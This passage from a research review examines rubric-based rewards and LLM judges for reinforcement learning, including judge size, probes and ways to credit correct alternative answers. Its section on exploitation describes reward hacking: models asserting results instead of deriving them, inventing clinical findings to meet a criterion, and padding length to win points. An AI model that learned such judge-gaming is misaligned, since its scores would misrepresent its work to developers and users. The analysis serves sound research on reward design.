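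The test resembles the winning reward, which may have given that reward an advantage. Ikezogwo and colleagues checked the error count against people's preferences on only 25 sets of images. The error count picked people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for rubric scores. But the model trained with rubrics also did worse when GPT-5 graded with rubrics. For garments pictured on a person, it scored 0.850, compared with 0.867 for the model trained with overall scores and 0.883 for the one trained with unlisted errors.

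Ikezogwo and colleagues write that every reward improved on the original model, but in the second column the rubric and the listed errors both did slightly worse than that model. With Qwen3.6-35B as the evaluator, rubric training improved the images from 7.11 to 5.91 (lower is better). The rubric, the overall score and the unlisted errors ranked in the same order under both evaluators, so there is better evidence that the rubric is a weaker reward than that it fails to help.

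Listing the errors failed because the lists varied too much. GPT-5-mini could describe the same flaw in different words and count it more than once, and it gave very different totals to nearly identical images. At one stage of training, it found no errors in 24.5% of images and as many as 26 in others. GRPO depends on comparing responses within a group, so this noise is especially harmful.

### Cheap judges as rewards

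A reward judge grades many responses at every step of training, so developers want it to be small. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with each of four judges, once giving the judge rubrics and once giving it only the question. The table shows the trained models' scores.

| Judge | With rubrics (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
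| Qwen-7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

They conclude that rubrics help smaller judges most. The 7B judge, which was the same size as the model it trained, gained 4.7 points, but the 14B judge gained almost nothing. A test on fixed pairs of responses supports the conclusion more strongly. In that test, rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better response and helped the smaller ones most.

A stronger judge may still be worth having. When Jayalath and colleagues replaced an 8B Llama judge with a 70B one, the final score rose from 0.48 to 0.54. However, another 70B Llama model did the final grading, and it may share some of the larger judge's preferences.

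Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubrics fixed and varied only the judge. They used Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics to train Qwen3-4B-Base. Some judges wrote a verdict on each criterion. Others were *probes*, simple classifiers that read the judge model's internal activations and estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. The researchers fitted each probe to GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 responses, at a cost of about $2.43.

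GPT-4o scored the trained models. Training raised the score from 0.232 to 0.643 with a 1.7B probe and to 0.594 with an 8B judge that wrote its verdicts. Judging with the probe also took less than a tenth as long. A judge smaller than the model in training can provide a useful reward, though this one relied on both a detailed rubric and example verdicts from GPT-4o.

The most accurate judge did not give the best reward. On fixed responses, the 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o more than the 1.7B probe did, but the model trained with it reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly full marks, so GRPO had few differences in score to learn from. Developers who choose a reward judge by its benchmark accuracy could therefore pick a poor one.

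### What a model can learn to exploit

An answer-key criterion is easiest to exploit when the judge passes a response for mentioning a point without establishing it. Xie and colleagues found this weakness in a 1.7B judge that wrote its verdicts. In 33.7% of its decisions, it passed a criterion that GPT-4o marked as unmet. One response stated that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, and the judge passed it on a criterion that also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. The responses were fixed, so the figure measures the opportunity for exploitation but doesn't show how much a model would exploit it during training.

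Training could make this worse. Suppose a model can derive a result correctly 60% of the time, and the judge catches every failed derivation. If the judge also passes 90% of responses that assert the result without deriving it, the model earns more reward on average by asserting the result than by trying to prove it. Much stronger judges can make this kind of mistake too, as they did when they gave flawed proofs credit for following a marking scheme.

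Criteria that combine several requirements create a related problem. One rubric from Jayalath and colleagues, for a tuberculosis case report, has a single yes-or-no criterion that requires primary and secondary contacts with their names, relationships, addresses, telephone numbers, dates of exposure and quarantine status. A lenient judge would teach the model to include just enough of these details to pass, while a strict judge would give a response missing one detail no more credit than a response missing all of them. Separate criteria for each detail would avoid both problems.

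Another of their rubrics rewards made-up findings. A doctor supplies notes on a 71-year-old man with a stroke and asks for a formal report. One criterion requires the report to state that he has no chest pain, breathlessness, fainting, diabetes or high blood pressure, and has had no recent falls. The notes mention none of this, and they record a blood pressure of 148/90. The model can meet the criterion only by making findings up. The judge's prompt contains only the criterion and the response, so the judge can't check the findings against the notes. If the model learns to make up findings, they may also appear in later estimated answers and in the criteria written from those answers.

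A reward can also have the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics include "pitfall" criteria with negative weights, such as one for failing to mention the risks of overcorrecting acidosis. One of their reward formulas gives pitfalls a positive weight, which works only if each criterion describes avoiding a mistake. If the acidosis criterion were used in that formula unchanged, the model would earn points for leaving out the warning. Xie and colleagues guarded against this by telling the judge to treat every pitfall as something to avoid.

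Longer responses can score higher under either form. Each extra sentence is another chance to include an item on an answer key, and a longer response can look more complete to a judge with open criteria. To discourage this, Jayalath and colleagues subtracted a full point, enough to cancel a perfect rubric score, from responses of more than 750 tokens (word fragments).

The physics judges gave full marks to some worthless answers, which suggests that a confident tone is more likely to raise a score under open criteria. However, the training scores above don't separate tone from content, so we can only guess how far a model would learn to exploit this.

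People can check whether a higher reward reflects better work by reading the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Xie and colleagues compared 100 pairs of answers this way. They preferred the trained model's answer in 72 pairs and were undecided in 13, while GPT-4o, grading with the rubric, scored the trained model's answer higher in 80. Most of the improvement in that experiment was apparently real, at least to readers from the team that had trained the model.

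## Can one rubric give the answer and still accept other answers?

Rubric writers have several ways to keep an answer key and still accept correct responses that it leaves out. These ways differ in how much the writer must know beforehand and how much the judge must decide.

### Listing the acceptable answers

The simplest way is to list every answer or route that should earn the points. The marking scheme for the Olympiad polynomial problem does this for the lemma, giving full points for either a Rolle or a Descartes proof. The judge's job barely changes, because it still compares the response with stated content, but the author has to think of every route in advance. A student who used Newton's inequalities would still lose both points because the scheme doesn't list that route.

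*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* cites evidence that grading against a single reference solution causes problems for answers that reason differently. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions, a model graded each solution against one reference. It disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by reasoning that differed from the reference. This is a reason to list more reference solutions, but it doesn't show that a longer list would fix the problem.

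### Crediting what a step achieves

A rubric's author can also specify what a step must accomplish and leave the method open. The survey recommends this for law exams in which candidates write an opinion on an invented case. Under German examination law, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weakly argued solution may earn fewer points. The survey therefore proposes giving credit for stating the legal requirement, applying the facts to it and weighing the arguments, whatever conclusion the candidate reaches.

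This is enough when a dispute affects only the conclusion, but sometimes the answer to one question determines whether another arises. In the survey's example, a candidate who gives a defensible "no" to question A has no reason to discuss question B, so the judge should neither award nor deduct points for B unless the task asks for it anyway.

If the "no" is wrong, any later problem it causes is a *follow-on error*, and German law forbids examiners to penalise the same mistake twice. The judge grades the later steps against the candidate's own decision and deducts further points only for a new mistake in B. The same applies to calculations. Suppose a 2 kg object moves at 10 metres per second, but a student works out 12 and correctly calculates a kinetic energy of 144 joules from that speed. The student loses the energy mark as well as the speed mark if the criterion is "states 100 joules",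 but keeps the energy mark if it is "calculates the energy correctly from the speed found".

Separate paths also complicate the total. Suppose A is worth four points and B six. If the total stays at ten, a candidate who deals perfectly with A and rightly stops there gets only 4 out of 10. If the total drops to four, the same candidate gets full marks for much less work. The rubric's author has to write a separate path with its own points so that equally good work can earn an equal score.

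This design requires the author to know where solutions can divide and what each path is worth. The judge must decide whether the "no" was defensible and record whether the candidate forgot a missing step or the step never arose. The survey recommends that the judge send any unforeseen path to the examiner.

According to the survey, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers with alternative paths or follow-on errors. The survey proposes a test in which a tester changes an early decision in a real answer and rewrites the later steps to fit. The score should change only as the examiner's rule allows, and the judge should still catch a new mistake planted in a later step.

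Credit for separate steps can also hide a fundamental error. The survey describes a study by Karp and colleagues that used the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. A judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examining committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. The survey suggests that examiners define in advance which errors should make an answer fail, but nobody has tested whether such a rule would have helped here.

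### The muscle question again

Both designs change only the second criterion of the muscle rubric, which required the response to mention the detachment of the cross-bridges. A list of routes might read:

- The response states at least one of the following: ATP lets the myosin head detach from actin; the energy from splitting ATP re-cocks the myosin head; ATP powers the pump that returns calcium to its store.

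A criterion about what the step achieves might read:

- The response correctly explains how a process that uses ATP lets the muscle contract, or contract again.

A fourth response is useful here. It names both proteins and describes ATP as the energy source. It then says that ATP powers the pump that moves sodium out of the muscle fibre and potassium in, so that the next nerve signal can trigger a contraction. This is correct, but it isn't on the list. These are the scores out of 10, again worked through by hand:

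| Response | Original key | List of routes | What the step achieves, judge who knows the physiology | What the step achieves, judge who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy source and both proteins, no mechanism | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Re-cocking and the calcium pump | 6.67 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sodium and potassium pump | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 or 10 | 10 |
| False account of the calcium pump | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10 |

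With the list, a judge without knowledge of physiology can give the response about re-cocking full marks and still limit the false account to 6.67. The judge must read closely, because the false account also mentions a calcium pump and differs only in the direction of flow. The response about sodium loses marks only because the author didn't think of that answer.

The criterion about what the step achieves can cover that response too, though a strict examiner might think the sodium pump too remote from contraction. But a judge without knowledge of the physiology will also give the false account full marks, which is a worse result than the original key produced.

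### Dropping requirements that don't improve a response

A rubric's author can also make room for other answers by removing criteria that good answers don't need. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each criterion before it enters a rubric.

In one example, a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the rubric so far has one criterion, "Select (C) 29." A model proposes a second criterion, that the response must check the options in at least two separate steps. One could test the new criterion by writing a response that meets it, editing the response until it no longer does, and asking a model which version is better. But the edit removes all the reasoning and leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the longer version wins and the criterion looks useful.

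The system therefore also starts from a good response that breaks the proposed criterion. A model writes the best such response it can, for instance "29 is the only option not divisible by 3." The model then edits the response to meet the criterion by adding a two-step check of the options. The comparing model rates the two versions as equally good, which shows that the extra requirement adds nothing. The system accepts a criterion only if meeting it makes the response better in both comparisons.

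Yang and colleagues tested the resulting rubrics on nine sets of paired responses, where one response in each pair is known to be better. The rubrics picked the better response 79.24% of the time on average. Without the comparison that starts from an alternative response, the average fell to 76.11%. Rubrics that the same model wrote in one go averaged 71.07%. These averages don't show whether correct responses that took unusual routes did better.

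The author doesn't have to list routes for this test, but a model has to generate at least one good response that fails the criterion. The model that compares responses also has to identify that response as good. Yang and colleagues warn that it may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code.

The test also looks for criteria that add nothing, but other criteria can exclude correct answers too. Adding detachment to the response about re-cocking would make it more complete, so the comparing model would probably prefer the new version and the detachment criterion would survive. The demand for advice that made the security rubrics too strict might also survive, since a report with good advice is arguably better than one without it.

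### Learning from attempts that differ

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for faults in a rubric by applying it to real attempts at the task. In their invented example, a user asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires the column, the correct sums and no changes to other sheets. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. A third uses formulas but also changes the style of a header on another sheet.

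The comparison shows that the rubric doesn't distinguish formulas from pasted numbers, although only formulas will update when the user edits the figures. The rubric also doesn't say whether restyling a header counts as changing a sheet. A model then adds or rewords criteria and regrades the attempts. Hasanbeig and colleagues look for unfair criteria in the same way. If many attempts fail a criterion, a model re-examines the evidence to see whether the attempts or the criterion is at fault.

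The rubric's author doesn't have to foresee the alternatives, because they appear in the attempts. But someone still has to decide which differences matter. Hasanbeig and colleagues think the user plainly wants totals that update, though the request doesn't say so. A criterion that requires formulas would fail a column of correct numbers.

The researchers tested RubricCraft's rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks with outputs from three frontier models. The benchmark's program compares cells with a reference workbook, and the researchers counted an output as wrong when fewer than 80% of the required cells matched. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task alone. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the program accepted, while the task-only rubrics failed 2.6%.

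In one task, the user wanted typed-in values replaced by formulas where appropriate. One output linked a cell to another cell that held the same value, 0.053. The program failed the output for its differences from the reference, the first of which was this link. The judge, using a RubricCraft criterion that accepted equivalent links, gave the output full marks. Allowing equivalents can therefore work, at least when a frontier model can open the workbook and check.

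The first drafts of the rubrics did about as well as the revised versions, so most of this success did not come from revision. The model that wrote the drafts could see how the reference solution differed from the original workbook. Another set of rubrics was revised based on attempts by three different models. Model reviewers examined 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks.

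Some of the harmful revisions accepted a mistake that all three models had made. When the attempts agree, the key may be too narrow, but the models may also share an error.

### Keeping the expert's answer from setting the requirements

Tkachenko and colleagues tried a step in which one model compared a response with an expert's answer and listed the response's flaws, and another model turned those flaws into new criteria. They report that the criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which could penalise valid alternatives. They give no figures for this and did not adopt the step.

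The final system still lets the rubric author see expert material where a benchmark supplies it. For HealthBench, this is a physician's response. Tkachenko and colleagues treat these responses as examples, not ideal answers, because the responses don't score highly on HealthBench's own expert rubrics. Either the responses are often poor or the rubrics require more than a competent physician would write.

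The system looks for omissions using a model's attempt at a perfect response. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists what is missing, and another model turns the omissions into criteria. That model's instructions describe the response as "one valid derivation among many" and tell it to ignore omissions that matter only to that derivation.

If a response could meet a criterion and still be wrong about the main question, the author must also drop that criterion or give it the lowest weight. In the muscle rubric, the false account meets the criteria about energy and the two proteins, so both get the lowest weight. The detachment criterion excludes re-cocking, so under the rule against excluding other valid routes, the author must drop it or lower its weight too. If the author lowers it, all three criteria have equal weights again and nothing has changed. If the author drops it, the response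 about re-cocking gets full marks, but so does the false account.

Tkachenko and colleagues found that their whole process raised the average rank correlation with expert-rubric scores from 0.364 to 0.428, but they did not measure how much these rules help. An expert rubric can also be too narrow, so closer agreement with it doesn't show that correct responses that take a different approach score higher.

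### Sending mismatches to a better judge

A weak judge could pass the responses that match the key and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. The rubric's author then needs to know only one good answer, and the weak judge only has to check whether a response matches it. Under the original muscle key, the responses about re-cocking and sodium and the false account would all go to a judge that knows the physiology.

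Most of the results the survey cites are for a different trigger, where the judge refers answers it is unsure about. Jung, Brahman and Choi found that this can keep a judge's agreement with people at a chosen level on the answers it grades itself, provided those answers resemble the ones used to set it up. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that it improved agreement on a physics exam. But a weak judge may be quite sure that an unfamiliar answer is wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to when the key is too narrow. The survey therefore recommends sending solutions the key didn't foresee to the examiner, however confident the judge is. It doesn't describe any test of referring every answer that fails to match the key.

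In a calculus exam studied by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, about 70% of items had to be referred to people before the grading was as accurate as human grading. The person who takes over an item should form a view before seeing the first verdict, because second readers tend to move towards a grade they have already seen.

Another drawback is that the second judge can accept wrong responses that the first rejected. Using the figures from the earlier invented model, suppose 50 of 100 responses are correct and 10 of those 50 depart from the key. A weak judge with the key accepts 40 correct responses and 2.5 wrong ones on average. If the other 57.5 go to a strong judge with open criteria, which accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 9 more correct responses but also nearly 5 more wrong ones.

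The share of right verdicts rises from 87.5% to about 92%, but the number of wrong responses accepted almost triples. If accepting a wrong response is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the referral does more harm than good. A person who made no mistakes would avoid this harm but would have to read more than half of the responses.

### Does "or an equivalent" defeat the purpose?

If a criterion states the answer and then adds "or an equivalent", a weak judge must decide whether an unfamiliar answer is equivalent, which may be as hard as grading without the key. In the muscle table, this addition raised the false account's score from 6.67 to 10. In the proof study, flexible instructions also made two weaker judges less accurate, though they helped the strongest judge tested.

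Judges may also fail to use the freedom they have. The survey describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners had disagreed about points the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible.

The objection doesn't apply to a closed list of answers, because the judge still only has to match the response against the list. It is also weaker where the judge can check equivalence directly. A judge that can multiply can accept any correct factorization of 8051, and one that can open a workbook can follow a link and compare the values. In these cases, the rubric's author can replace "or an equivalent" with a description of the check.

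The judge could also flag a different answer without deciding whether it is correct. It could mark the detachment criterion as met, as not met because the response gives no mechanism, or as undecided because the response gives another mechanism. A judge that knows no physiology can probably tell these apart, so only undecided responses would need a better judge. This helps only if a better judge exists, and there may be none when the graded model is the strongest one available.

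An author can also limit how many points the judge can award at its discretion. The survey suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for things such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw, with a written reason for each award. On a ten-point question, a weak judge could then give the false account at most one undeserved point, but the same limit would apply to the responses about re-cocking and sodium.

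When none of these replies is available, the choice depends on the judge's error rates. Suppose that, in the same 100 responses, an allowance leads the weak judge to accept 6 of the 10 correct responses that depart from the key, up from 2. That gain of four is canceled if the judge also accepts four more of the 50 wrong responses, which would raise the share of wrong responses it accepts from 5% to 13%. If accepting a wrong response counts three times as much as rejecting a correct one, the allowance stops being worthwhile when that share reaches just under 8%.
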